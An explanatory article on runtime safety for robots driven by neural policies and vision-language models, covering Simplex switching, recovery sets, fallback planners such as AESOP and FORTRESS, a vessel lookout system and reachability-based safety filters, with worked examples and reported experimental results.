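The backup controller doesn't need to be able to do the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. A large pretrained model can propose any action, but it controls the machine only while the conditions for safety hold.

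Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the robot safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives a switching rule that a computer can check at every step. The decision module predicts the state x′ that would follow from the nominal policy's next action and switches to the backup if x′ is outside S.

To find S, they start from the backup's region of attraction, the states from which it provably brings the robot back to stable motion. They then remove every state that breaks a safety limit, because stable motion isn't always safe. For example, their delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of its path because the sidewalk is about 2 m wide, but a controller could swing farther than that before settling on the path.

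### Why the rule works for a pallet

Suppose a pallet blocks the warehouse aisle. A laser scanner measures the distance d to it, and wheel sensors measure the speed v. The backup brakes at a = 1 m/s², so

S = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/2a}

At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs 1.125 m to stop and covers 15 cm in one control step, so the decision module lets the nominal policy hold that speed only while d is at least 1.275 m.

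The robot never hits the pallet because it starts in S and never leaves. The decision module lets the nominal policy act only after checking that the next state is in S. When the backup acts, each centimeter of travel shortens the remaining stopping distance by a centimeter, so the robot stays in S until it stops. S is therefore a recovery set for the braking controller. This proof doesn't depend on the quality of the nominal policy, so the policy could be a neural network that nobody understands.

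The proof assumes that the brakes deliver 1 m/s², that the pallet stays where it is and that the measurements are accurate. Engineers can cover small errors by adding a margin to the threshold. If the scanner can be wrong by up to 3 cm, for example, the threshold rises to 1.305 m.

### Where a VLM's reading breaks the argument

The scanner doesn't detect the puddle, so the robot depends on a VLM to report it. The check that the next state is in S is the step that fails, because S depends on where the hazards are and the decision module has no information about the puddle until the VLM reports it.

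Suppose the VLM first flags the bleach puddle when the robot is 0.8 m away. One step earlier, the floor counted as clear and the robot was well inside S. With the puddle taken into account, the robot is outside S because it needs 1.125 m to stop. It therefore rolls into the bleach even though the backup controller works as designed.

Two properties of a distance measurement prevented this with the pallet. First, the distance to a fixed object can't fall by more than 15 cm per step at this speed, so looking one step ahead is enough. Second, the scanner's error has a known limit, which a 3 cm margin covers. A VLM's verdict, by contrast, can change from "clear" to "hazard" between two frames because the glare on the floor has shifted, and no margin in centimeters makes up for a puddle that the VLM has missed.

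Zheng and colleagues describe the same weakness more generally. A monitor that checks logical conditions, such as "no liquid in the path", needs software to turn camera images into those terms. If the software makes an error, its output can still be in the correct format but invalidate all the reasoning that follows. They recommend that the software report "unknown" when it is uncertain or its operating assumptions no longer hold, so that the decision module can treat missing knowledge as a reason for caution.

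Another option is to make the safety decision without using images or language. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes a robot policy called FEARL that bases the safety-critical choice of action on a few range and position measurements, which makes formal verification more practical. Choosing which object to approach may require vision and language, but these measurements can show whether moving forward would cause a collision. The paper argues that many safety constraints can be checked this way, although the bleach example cannot.

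### Alarms that can only add switches

A robot can have both kinds of protection if the conventional check always has the last word:

- The nominal policy acts if x′ is in S and no semantic alarm is active.
- The backup acts in every other case.

The "and" preserves the original proof because a VLM alarm can take control away from the nominal policy, but a "clear" from the VLM can't override the scanner. If the VLM misses the puddle, the robot is still as well protected against pallets as it was without the VLM. A false alarm makes the robot brake unnecessarily. With "or", a mistaken "clear" from the VLM could send the robot into a pallet.

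The proof also holds only if the conventional check covers the response that a semantic alarm triggers. If the alarm makes the robot swerve into a side aisle instead of braking, the decision module has to check that path for collisions too.

Nesti and colleagues built a computer platform that suits this arrangement. It uses a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. The neural networks run under Linux in one virtual machine, and the safety monitor, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors run in the other. If a network crashes or misses a deadline, the backup can still move the robot. They tested the design on a small rover and on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. A VLM would belong in the Linux virtual machine and would send only its alarms to the safety monitor. Nesti and colleagues left monitoring of unfamiliar inputs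 to future work, so their experiments don't show how well semantic alarms would work.

A semantic reading can also make the conventional check stricter without triggering a switch. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes such a system. A control barrier function h(x) represents how much safety margin is left, and the controller limits how quickly that margin can shrink. In one common form, the limit is

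h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)

A robot with 1 m of margin can use up to 20 cm of it in the next step if γ = 0.2, but only 5 cm if γ = 0.05. In the 2026 system, a VLM runs separately from the fast control loop, and the software turns the probabilities of the VLM's next word into a caution score. A higher score makes the controller more conservative, up to a cap based on the robot's surroundings and motion. The robot can therefore keep farther from a person than from a box of the same size, while the geometric check applies to both.

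### A monitor that never fired

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, tested a semantic Simplex design in the CARLA driving simulator. The nominal policy was LMDrive, a driving VLA, and the backup was CARLA's rule-based driver, which had a detailed map and the true positions of other road users. After a switch, the backup drove 40% slower, kept 5 m from the car ahead and didn't change lanes.

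The decision module compared the VLA's planned path with the navigation command, without using a VLM. Before a left turn at a junction, for example, the planned path had to point at least 20° to the left. The module also required the car to start moving within about 1.5 s of pressing the accelerator. The direction check was off inside junctions to avoid false alarms, because once a car is turning, its planned path is nearly straight relative to its own heading.

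Neither condition triggered a switch in 96 route runs, even though the cars completed less than half of each route on average. The conditions evidently didn't cover the failures that occurred.

The results below are for a fine-tuned version of LMDrive on 16 routes, with five repetitions. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic violations. "Enriched text", Li and colleagues' main method, rewrites the VLA's text input to connect each maneuver with relevant hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing where the car will turn.

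| Setup | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 32.5 | 44.9% |
| VLA with semantic monitor | 33.2 | 44.5% |
| VLA with time-to-collision monitor | 22.0 | 33.7% |
| VLA with enriched text | 40.5 | 51.9% |
| VLA with enriched text and semantic monitor | 35.7 | 48.6% |

The semantic monitor lowered the score of the car with enriched text by almost five points, even though it never switched controllers. Li and colleagues attribute this to a limit on steering and acceleration that the monitor's software applied at every step. The enriched text led the VLA to steer sharply around hazards, and the limit cut those maneuvers short. This explanation is plausible because the limit was the only part of the monitor that could affect the car. But the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

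The time-to-collision monitor caused more problems. It braked hard, often unnecessarily, whenever a collision was less than 2 s away at the current speeds. Some cars stopped and restarted until the simulator classed them as blocked and ended the run. A similar rule would make the warehouse robot brake 3 m from a pallet, although it needs only 1.125 m. Letting a conventional check override other decisions therefore hurts performance if its threshold is much stricter than the backup requires.

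### A VLM that stops an arm

In 2026, a low-cost robot arm used the combined design with an actual VLM. A geometric check examined every movement command, while a small VLM beside the control loop counted the human hands in the camera image. The arm held still if the VLM found a hand; otherwise, the geometric check could route it around obstacles. In one continuous run, a person alternately put a box and a hand in the arm's path. The arm went around the box, stayed still in all six periods when the VLM reported a hand, and resumed each time the hand was gone.

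A hand can appear just after the VLM has reported an ordinary object, so the arm also kept farther from the object as that verdict grew older. In simplified simulations, this was safer than relying fully on the latest verdict until the next one arrived. However, if the VLM's reply contained no recognizable number, the arm's software counted zero hands. Treating an unreadable reply as an alarm would be safer.

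### When the backup is unsafe in the new scene

A verified backup is guaranteed to be safe only under the conditions its proof assumes. Braking at 1 m/s² may be realistic on dry concrete, but with wet wheels the robot might brake at only 0.3 m/s². It would then need 3.75 m to stop from full speed, which is too far if a pallet is 2 m ahead. Jäger and colleagues therefore require the decision module to account for the assumptions behind the backup's guarantee and to switch before they stop holding. If a VLM reports a wet floor early enough, the decision module can use the lower braking rate to calculate S.

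Stopping can also be the wrong response even if the brakes work perfectly. A robot parked in the middle of the spill has bleach on its wheels and may block the person who comes to clean up. Under the formal definition, it still counts as being in a recovery set if its state contains only position and speed. Stopping is a more basic problem for the upright pendulum in the experiments of Nesti and colleagues, which falls over if its motor stops.

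A robot therefore needs more than one fallback, and a slow reasoner may take several seconds to choose between them. If the robot keeps driving normally during that time, it may pass the last point from which it could reach the best fallback.

### How AESOP keeps its options open

The AESOP planner of Sinha and colleagues solves this problem by planning for several possible futures at once. It uses model predictive control, in which software plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, then replans from the new state.

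At each step, AESOP computes one nominal plan toward the goal and one recovery plan for each available fallback. Let uᵢ(k) be the action in plan i that lies k steps ahead, with plan 0 as the nominal plan. The planner makes the nominal plan as good as possible under these constraints:

- Every plan obeys the robot's equations of motion and its limits on position, speed and control inputs.
- Each recovery plan i ends in its recovery set Rᵢ by the end of the planning horizon, which is T steps long and longer than K.
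- All plans share their first action: uᵢ(0) = u₀(0).
- The recovery plans share their actions while the slow reasoner runs: uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for k = 0, …, K.

Because the first action is shared, a step toward the goal is also the first step of every recovery plan. The longer shared stretch lets the robot wait for the slow reasoner's output before choosing a fallback.

The procedure runs as follows:

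1. In ordinary operation, the planner selects a set of fallbacks that the robot can reach, computes all the plans and carries out the shared first action.
2. If the fast detector raises an alarm, the planner fixes the list of fallbacks and sends it to the slow reasoner.
3. While the robot waits, the planner updates the plans at every step. It shortens both K and T by one step each time, so that waiting can't postpone the recovery.
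4. If the answer is a fallback, the robot follows that recovery plan. If the answer is zero, it returns to ordinary operation.

Suppose a side aisle is 3 m ahead of the warehouse robot, and the puddle lies beyond it. The robot can stop or turn into the aisle, which it can enter at no more than 0.5 m/s. The slow reasoner may take 4.3 s to answer, but at full speed the robot would pass the aisle after 2 s. The shared actions could slow the robot to 0.5 m/s in the first second, over a distance of 1 m, and then hold that speed for 3.3 s, over another 1.65 m. When the answer is due, the robot is 35 cm from the aisle and can still stop or turn.

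### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find at least one recovery plan at the start, a robot that follows this procedure always stays within its state and control limits and always has at least one fallback available. If the slow reasoner selects a fallback, the robot reaches the corresponding recovery set within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

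The proof reuses old plans. After the robot carries out the shared first action, the rest of each recovery plan is still valid. In ordinary operation, the planner then needs one more action to fill the horizon, and by the definition of a recovery set, some action will keep the robot inside it. The old plan plus this action is therefore always available.

The theorem assumes that the robot moves exactly as the model predicts, that the planner knows the robot's true state, that the recovery sets are valid and that every answer arrives within K steps. Even if these assumptions hold, the fast detector and the slow reasoner can be wrong. If the detector misses a burning landing pad, the drone can land on it without violating any limit in the theorem.

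The theorem also guarantees only one available fallback in ordinary operation, which would leave the slow reasoner nothing to choose between. To avoid this in their simulations, Sinha and colleagues solved the planning problem for different combinations of at least two fallbacks and used the feasible solution with the lowest objective value. The planner ran at about 42 Hz on the processor of a Jetson AGX Orin, so planning took far less time than the slow reasoner.

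### Simulated recoveries and real flights

They tested the planner in 500 simulated drone flights with four possible landing areas: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a parking lot. A dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment between 1 and 4 s into each flight, and the simulation allowed the slow reasoner up to 1.5 s to choose a landing area. The comparison covered three planners:

| Planner | Reached the chosen landing area |
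|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the slow reasoner has answered | 15% |
| Keeps recovery plans ready but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

Keeping recovery plans ready made little difference unless the planner also allowed for the slow reasoner's delay. In one example, a drone whose planner ignored the delay could reach the grassy fields when the query began. As the drone flew on, the planner replaced its recovery plans for the fields with plans for the rooftop and the parking lot. The slow reasoner then chose a field the drone could no longer reach, and the drone crash-landed outside the safe areas. AESOP slowed the drone during the same wait and landed it in the field.

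The 100% success rate follows largely from the theorem, since the simulation kept the delay within the bound the theorem assumes. The simulation is still a useful check because the planner used a simplified model of the drone, while the simulator used the full equations of motion. A run counted as a success if the drone reached the area the slow reasoner had chosen, whether or not the choice was sensible. The 1.5 s bound was optimistic, since the GPT-3.5 queries for the real drone took about twice that long on average.

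For the real flights, Sinha and colleagues used a 10 s planning horizon and limited the drone to 1 m/s. Its task was to land on a red box. When another drone was already there, it pulled back while it waited for the slow reasoner's answer, then landed on a blue box. When drones occupied both boxes, it flew to the holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the alarm. The drone slowed down and waited until the slow reasoner classified the keyboard as harmless, then sped up again and landed on the red box.

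These flights demonstrated a few scenarios, so they don't establish a success rate. They also showed that the theorem's assumptions hold only approximately. The planner's model left out the extra lift a drone gets near a surface, and the external cameras tracking the drone had a blind spot above the blue box. The drone jumped upward slightly before landing on the box.

### Giving control back

A decision module that returns control to the nominal policy as soon as the state looks safe can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose the warehouse robot is 1.27 m from the pallet at 1.5 m/s, just below the threshold of 1.275 m. The backup brakes for one step, and the robot is then 1.125 m away at 1.4 m/s. The robot could hold this lower speed for another step and still pass the check, so the nominal policy regains control after a tenth of a second and loses it one step later. Nesti and colleagues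 warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. This can happen even when each controller is stable by itself.

One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the backup stays in control. Jäger and colleagues return control to the nominal policy only if

x′ ∈ S and t ≥ t_switch + T_d

where t_switch is the time of the switch and T_d is the dwell time. Li and colleagues chose a minimum of 20 steps, or about 1 s, although their monitor never made a switch that would have tested it. Another remedy is hysteresis, which uses a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. For example, the backup could take over when a VLM's hazard score rises above 0.7 and give control back only when the score falls below 0.3.

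For a semantic hazard, the robot has to store the hazard's location and keep the alarm active until a new view of that spot shows that the hazard has gone. A delay alone isn't enough. Once the warehouse robot has stopped in front of the puddle, its speed is zero and the scanner detects no obstacle. The puddle may also be too close for the front camera to see, so the VLM could classify the floor as clear, and the robot would then drive into the bleach.

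The low-cost arm had a similar failure in a test that relied entirely on the latest verdict. Its camera software lost track of an obstacle for four control steps, so the path appeared clear and the arm moved on. When the software found the obstacle again, the arm's tool was already inside the obstacle's estimated outline. The rule for putting an object down at a previously occupied spot was stricter and required the spot to look clear in eight consecutive frames.

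AESOP returns to ordinary operation as soon as the slow reasoner outputs zero. The theorem still holds because the recovery plans are valid at that moment. But a harmless object that stays in view, such as the keyboard, could slow the drone repeatedly unless the fast detector is trained on the slow reasoner's outputs, as Sinha and colleagues propose.

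## Choosing among fallback responses

AESOP's planner can keep several fallbacks feasible, but the slow reasoner still has to choose the right one. Stopping is the usual default. Milder responses interrupt the task less, and in some scenes the robot should move away instead, but most alternatives to stopping require more information from the monitor than an alert that something is wrong.

| Response | What the monitor has to know |
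|---|---|
| Continue | The anomaly can't harm the robot or anyone else, even after the robot has passed |
| Slow down | Something may be wrong, and nothing close behind will run into the robot |
| Keep more distance | Where the hazard is and how far its effects reach |
| Pause and look again | Waiting here is safe, and another view could settle the question |
| Ask a person | How long an answer takes, and what is safe to do until then |
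| Retreat | The way back is still clear |
| Stop | This spot will stay safe until someone comes |
| Go to another safe place | Where that place is, whether it is still safe, and which route avoids other hazards |

A robot can slow down on the fast detector's alarm alone, because slowing down requires little information. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera shows a shiny patch 5 m ahead. The robot could slow down, pause 2 m short of the patch and compare views from two positions to check whether it is a puddle or a reflection. A reflection shifts as the camera moves, but the edge of a puddle does not. If the VLM then reads "bleach" on a bottle, the robot could back away and leave room for whoever cleans the floor.

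### When stopping adds risk

Christensen and colleagues point out that a vessel can't always stop to wait for a person, and that stopping can increase the danger. Suppose a boat catches fire 30 m from an autonomous ferry. If the ferry holds its position, it stays close to the fire, and the burning boat may drift toward it.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, the paper that introduced FORTRESS, treats a ladder and a person as harmless separately but a person on a ladder as a hazard, because a robot nearby could injure them. If a four-legged robot on a building site detects a worker on a ladder only when it is already at the foot of the ladder, it would do better to walk slowly away than to stop, because stopping would leave it where the worker will step down.

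In both cases, the danger comes from where the robot is rather than how it is moving, so the monitor has to report the hazard's location as well as its existence.

### Harmless or dangerous

Before choosing a fallback, the slow reasoner must decide whether the anomaly requires one. In the 2024 air taxi test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4 with reasoning was the most accurate model, catching 89% of dangerous anomalies with a 10% false alarm rate. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose to fall back for 52% of the dangerous anomalies and 46% of the harmless ones, which is close to guessing. GPT-3.5 without reasoning caught 97% of the dangerous anomalies but also chose to fall back for 54% of the harmless ones.

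The test scored only the choice between continuing and falling back. A poor choice among the listed fallbacks counted the same as a good one, so the 89% doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have sent the aircraft to a suitable place.

The FORTRESS paper reports results for newer models on a slightly different question, whether a described scene is safe for the robot. On written driving scenes, OpenAI's o3-mini flagged 73% of the unsafe descriptions and 7% of the safe ones, while o4-mini flagged 88% and 15%. On descriptions recorded by a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction, o3-mini flagged 95% and 20%, and o4-mini flagged 100% and 30%. None of these results is clearly better than GPT-4's, but the scenes differ, and o3-mini and o4-mini are both small models from 2025.

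### Preparing safe places in advance

AESOP's fallbacks are places that engineers define by hand. FORTRESS finds them while the robot works, and does the slow part before any alarm.

Engineers write short descriptions of acceptable fallback locations, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone. From time to time, the VLM Molmo receives the camera image and one description, and returns the pixel coordinates of matching spots. The software uses depth measurements to convert these coordinates into 3D positions, which it stores. Meanwhile, a reasoning model lists the kinds of failure that could occur in these surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

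An embedding model then turns each failure mode into a vector m. The software compares it with the vector e of each of N descriptions of safe scenes. It uses the distance d(e, m), which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so a small distance means that a scene resembles the failure mode. The threshold Δ is the largest number for which at least (1 − α)N of the safe scenes are at a distance of Δ or more. During an emergency, the software describes the objects near a point x, embeds the description as e(x) and computes

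θ(x) = Δ − d(e(x), m)

The point counts as unsafe if θ(x) is above zero, meaning the point resembles the failure mode more closely than nearly all the safe scenes do.

Suppose the warehouse robot has 20 safe scenes, α is 0.05 and the failure mode is "chemical spill", so at least 19 scenes must be at or beyond the threshold Δ. If the closest scene is a mop bucket at 0.30 and the next is a wet-floor sign at 0.42, then Δ = 0.42. A spot beside the leaking bottle, at a distance of 0.25, gets θ = 0.17 and is unsafe. An empty stretch of aisle at 0.70 gets −0.28 and is safe. The mop bucket gets 0.12, so the robot would avoid it unnecessarily.

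Every failure mode has its own threshold and can produce false alarms. With ten modes and α = 0.05, as many as half of the safe scenes could trigger at least one false alarm, although different modes usually flag some of the same scenes. In practice, the most accurate embedding model in each of three tests flagged only 2% to 3% of the safe descriptions. On written drone scenes, longer lists of up to 50 modes generally separated safe from unsafe scenes better than short ones. One list included ordinary city features, such as "parked vehicle" and "tall building nearby". These probably did little harm because many safe scenes also resemble them, which makes their thresholds strict.

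After an alarm, the planner looks for a path to one of the stored places. It scores a path by the highest θ at any point, across all failure modes and ordinary collisions, and tries to make this as low as possible:

min over paths of [ max over hazards h and points x on the path of θₕ(x) ]

A path's score is determined by its worst point, so a long safe stretch can't make up for a brief pass through a fire. To find a path, the software grows a tree of short random moves from the robot's position and discards any move into an unsafe region. If it finds no safe path, it tries another stored place. In one simulation, a drone planned to land on the ground, then switched to a building when a skydiver and a box came down in its way.

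In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced a safe landing plan more than 90% of the time, and it failed when hazards occupied every roof. Given the same landing places and planner, AESOP's approach planned paths close to a fire truck and a rooftop party. Another method kept 4 m away from every detected object and often found no path because it couldn't tell harmless objects from dangerous ones.

On the real drone, asking Molmo for landing places before the alarm took 5.8 s, and listing failure modes, also before the alarm, took 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model. After the alarm, the safety check took 11 ms and the planner took 1.28 s, during which the warehouse robot would travel 1.9 m at full speed. With FORTRESS, the robot therefore still has to slow down or briefly hold its position. FORTRESS also avoids only what the object detector identifies, within a fixed radius. In the simulation,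 the detectors were unreliable at long range, so the drone looked again and replanned after at most 15 half-meter steps.

### A different best model for each robot

The researchers compared embedding models with reasoning models that judged each description directly. The boat and vehicle descriptions were synthetic, while the ANYmal descriptions came from the real robot. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy.

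| Model | Boat | Vehicle | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The best embedding model beat every reasoning model in each domain, but the best one differed between domains, and an engineer has to choose one before deployment. Voyage AI's model averaged 0.86 across the three domains, and o3-mini averaged 0.84. However, Voyage's model fell to 0.73 on the real robot, while o3-mini never fell below 0.83. The embedding models' clear advantage is speed, since o3-mini took 3.2 s per answer.

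The difference between domains also weakens one of the method's main advantages, that it needs only descriptions of safe scenes. Those are enough to set the thresholds and estimate false alarms, but not to estimate how many unsafe scenes the method will miss. On the ANYmal data, Qwen2 missed 18% of the unsafe descriptions, Voyage's model 41% and OpenAI's 49%. To measure miss rates in advance, engineers would need unsafe descriptions from the robot's own surroundings, including the odd wording that its object detector produces.

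The list of specific failure modes seems to matter. When the researchers replaced it with the single word "safe" and measured how close each scene was to that word, balanced accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.63.

### One approved path for a vessel

Semantic Lookout, the system that Christensen and colleagues built for their research vessel, gives the VLM much less freedom. After an alert, the software marks the water in a single camera image and samples short, straight paths ahead of the vessel. It keeps only those at least 40 pixels from anything that isn't water, then draws up to 15 of them, numbered, on the image. The VLM picks a path's number, or zero to hold position, and writes a short explanation for the operator. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot (about 0.5 m/s) until the operator takes over or the alert clears. The vessel also holds position if the VLM times out or gives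 an invalid answer.

The researchers tested the choices on 40 harbor scenes, ten each with a diver-down flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. They used an image editor to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people judged each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60% of them approved of it.

| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices |
|---|---|---|
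| GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

GPT-5 probably makes acceptable choices more often than a policy of always holding position, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the test had only 40 scenes. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of acceptable choices are 52% to 80% for GPT-5 and 31% to 60% for holding position. Small, unfamiliar cues caused most of the errors. The models recognized nearly all the fires but often mistook the diver-down flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy. They also sometimes described a hazard correctly and still picked an unsuitable path.

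Christensen and colleagues simulated the vessel's motion in the ten fire scenes and measured how its distance from the fire changed. With GPT-5's choices, the vessel was on average 0.3 m closer after 10 s, 1.1 m farther away after 30 s and 3.5 m farther away after 60 s. One scene, with a gain of 19.5 m, accounts for more than half of the total gain at 60 s. Keeping course brought the vessel 4.3 m closer on average. The slow start may be because the VLM can only choose paths that lead forward, even when a fire is straight ahead.

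In five live runs past a diver-down flag, the whole chain worked, from the alert to an operator docking the vessel by joystick. But the researchers triggered the alerts by hand, so the runs did not test detection. The VLM took about 30 s to answer.

### The international code for autonomous ships

Semantic Lookout's restrictions follow a 2024 draft of a safety code by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. As Christensen and colleagues quote it, the draft had four requirements that bear on fallbacks:

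- The system must be able to detect whether it is still in the conditions it was designed for.
- If the ship leaves its operating limits, it must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the crew and the operator.
- A person must be able to override automated navigation at all times and take control immediately.
- The navigation system can't change the voyage plan without approval.

A short path chosen from a list of approved maneuvers fits these rules because it doesn't change the voyage plan. A system like FORTRESS, which picks a new destination by itself, would fit them less easily.

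IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on July 1. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it covers cargo ships and is not yet mandatory. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when ashore. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. According to the contents list IMO published, the adopted text has separate sections on the fallback state and on human oversight.

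### Handing control to a person

A person who has the right to take control immediately may not be able to do so. Besides the experiments suggesting takeover times of more than 20 s, Christensen and colleagues cite survey results from conventional ships in which regaining an understanding of the situation could take minutes, including the walk to the controls. They also cite a controlled study in which operators performed worse when supervising three vessels instead of one. Having 20 s to respond instead of 60 s also affected how well they took over.

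An automatic fallback can help only between the VLM's answer and the operator's takeover. In the harbor tests, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort took about 16 s to answer. If an operator took over after 20 s, the vessel would have moved for 4 s and covered 2 m. In the live runs, the answer took 30 s, so the same operator would have taken over before the VLM chose a path. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning answered in 6.7 s and made an acceptable choice in 60% of the scenes, so it may be the better option when a person is ready to respond. The slower setting is more useful when the operator is busy with another vessel.

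The transfer itself can also be gradual. On Christensen and colleagues' vessel, the thrust command is

thrust = (1 − α) × automatic command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick command

where α rises from 0 to 1 as the operator takes over. Suppose the automatic system commands full thrust forward and the operator pulls the joystick fully back. At α = 0, the vessel still gets half thrust forward. The two commands cancel at α = ⅓, and only beyond that does the vessel begin to reverse its thrust. A gradual transfer avoids a sudden jolt, but the phase-in has to be short if the operator is trying to avoid a collision.

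Operators in the live runs wanted a constant, obvious display of who was in control. They preferred short phrases to dense text, and asked for hazards and paths to appear in the camera view so they didn't have to keep looking over at a map. A long explanation from a VLM could therefore slow operators down.

### Recovery after the alarm

An intervention can also fail after a correct alarm. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) tested a graded set of responses for robot arms in a system called RoboHarness-Zero. A VLM checks a VLA's progress about every eight seconds of robot motion and normally lets it continue. If the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, the VLM rewords the instruction. After two physical failures on the same step, or sooner if the robot drops something or moves unsafely, the VLM can write short programs that move the robot, then return control to the VLA.

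In one simulated kitchen task, the robot had to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on a cutting board. It stalled, so the VLM told it to place the green-handled peeler there. The robot brought a knife instead. The VLM then guided the gripper to the peeler and returned control to the VLA, which finished the task.

Across 200 scenes, supervision by GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a recent VLA, from 57.5% to 70.5%. Repeating the original instruction at regular intervals, without a VLM supervisor, gave 56.5%. Rewording the instruction, the mildest intervention, had the highest success rate. Runs in which the VLM did only this succeeded 19 times out of 31, while runs with a takeover succeeded 20 times out of 65. Takeovers usually followed harder failures, so this difference doesn't show that rewording would have worked better in the same situations.

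Shen and colleagues conclude that recovery is the main bottleneck. With GPT-6 Astra, 35 first interventions followed an error, and the robot later completed the affected step after 20 of them. In separate runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, the robot recovered from 11 of 35 failed skill attempts. The VLM also intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that failed both with and without supervision, so it nearly always detected a problem in those scenes.

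This result is good evidence that an alarm alone achieves little, but weaker evidence that detection is solved. Nobody independently labeled every stall, so the miss rate is unknown, and an intervention may have come too late or addressed the wrong problem. In 13 of the 48 scenes, the final obstacle was a decision, such as which object to pick up, rather than a physical movement. Waiting for the VLM also took up 87% of the running time, a delay that was acceptable in simulation but would be too long for a robot rolling toward a puddle.

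The takeover itself caused some of the failures. In three scenes that the VLA had solved alone, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second attempt. After five other takeovers, the VLA couldn't find or select its target. It had to resume from a position that the VLM had chosen, which may have looked unlike anything in its training data.

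## Reachability analysis with failures labelled by a vision-language model

In Shen and colleagues' tests, the VLM had to work out each takeover from scratch, and some takeovers caused new failures. Braking and landing are easier because engineers can prepare them in advance, but nobody has a ready-made routine for a robot arm that has lifted an open bag of candy by the wrong end. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, can compute such a routine. Given a definition of failure, it computes how to avoid the failure and the last moment at which avoiding it is still possible.

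### Working backward from failure

The method starts with the failure set, the states that the robot must avoid. A margin function ℓ(s) is negative for states in this set and positive for all others. For an obstacle, ℓ can be the signed distance to its surface.

A robot can be certain to fail well before it enters the failure set, like the warehouse robot when it is too close to the puddle to stop. The value function V(s) captures this. It is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from state s, if it always takes the best available action:

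V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The first term is the current margin, and the second is the best the robot can still achieve later. If V(s) is negative, every sequence of actions ends in failure. The recovery policy picks the action whose next state has the highest V.

A corridor of five cells is small enough to solve by hand. A puddle fills cell 5. In cells 1 and 2, the robot can back up one cell, stay or move forward one cell, but a wall keeps it from backing out of cell 1. Cells 3 and 4 slope steeply toward the puddle, so the robot rolls forward one cell whatever it does. Once in the puddle, it stays there. The margin ℓ is the number of cells to the puddle, or −1 in the puddle. The calculation starts with V = ℓ and applies the equation to every cell until the values stop changing.

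| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin ℓ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| V after one pass | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| V after two passes | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first pass, cell 4 drops to min{1, −1} = −1 because it leads only to the puddle. In the second pass, cell 3 drops to −1 because it leads only to cell 4. Cell 2 stays at 3 because the robot can still back up to cell 1. A third pass changes none of the values.

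Suppose the nominal policy always drives forward. It is allowed to enter cell 2, where V is 3. Its next action would lead to cell 3, where V is −1, so the recovery policy takes over and backs up to cell 1. A check that looked only for the puddle would have let the robot continue into cell 3. The Simplex architecture uses the same switching rule, but here the calculation automatically finds the largest possible recovery set (cells 1 and 2).

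### From cells to camera images

The classical method needs equations of motion and a formula for ℓ, and nobody has either for candy sliding out of a bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both with learned components. A world model replaces the equations of motion, and the state is its encoder's vector z, called the latent state. A classifier trained on labeled images supplies ℓ(z), which is negative if the image shows a failure. The monitors described earlier used world models only to raise alarms, but this method also uses one to train the recovery controller.

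A table of values is out of the question. One of the world models had a latent state of 544 numbers, so even ten possible values for each would give 10⁵⁴⁴ cells. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning. One network estimates V, and where the robot's actions are continuous, a second learns the recovery actions. Both practice on short sequences that the world model imagines, so this stage causes no real spills. The equation they solve is

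V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next latent state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes the repeated updates settle on a single answer. The finished system is a latent safety filter. It uses the same switching rule as in the corridor, but with a small positive threshold instead of zero.

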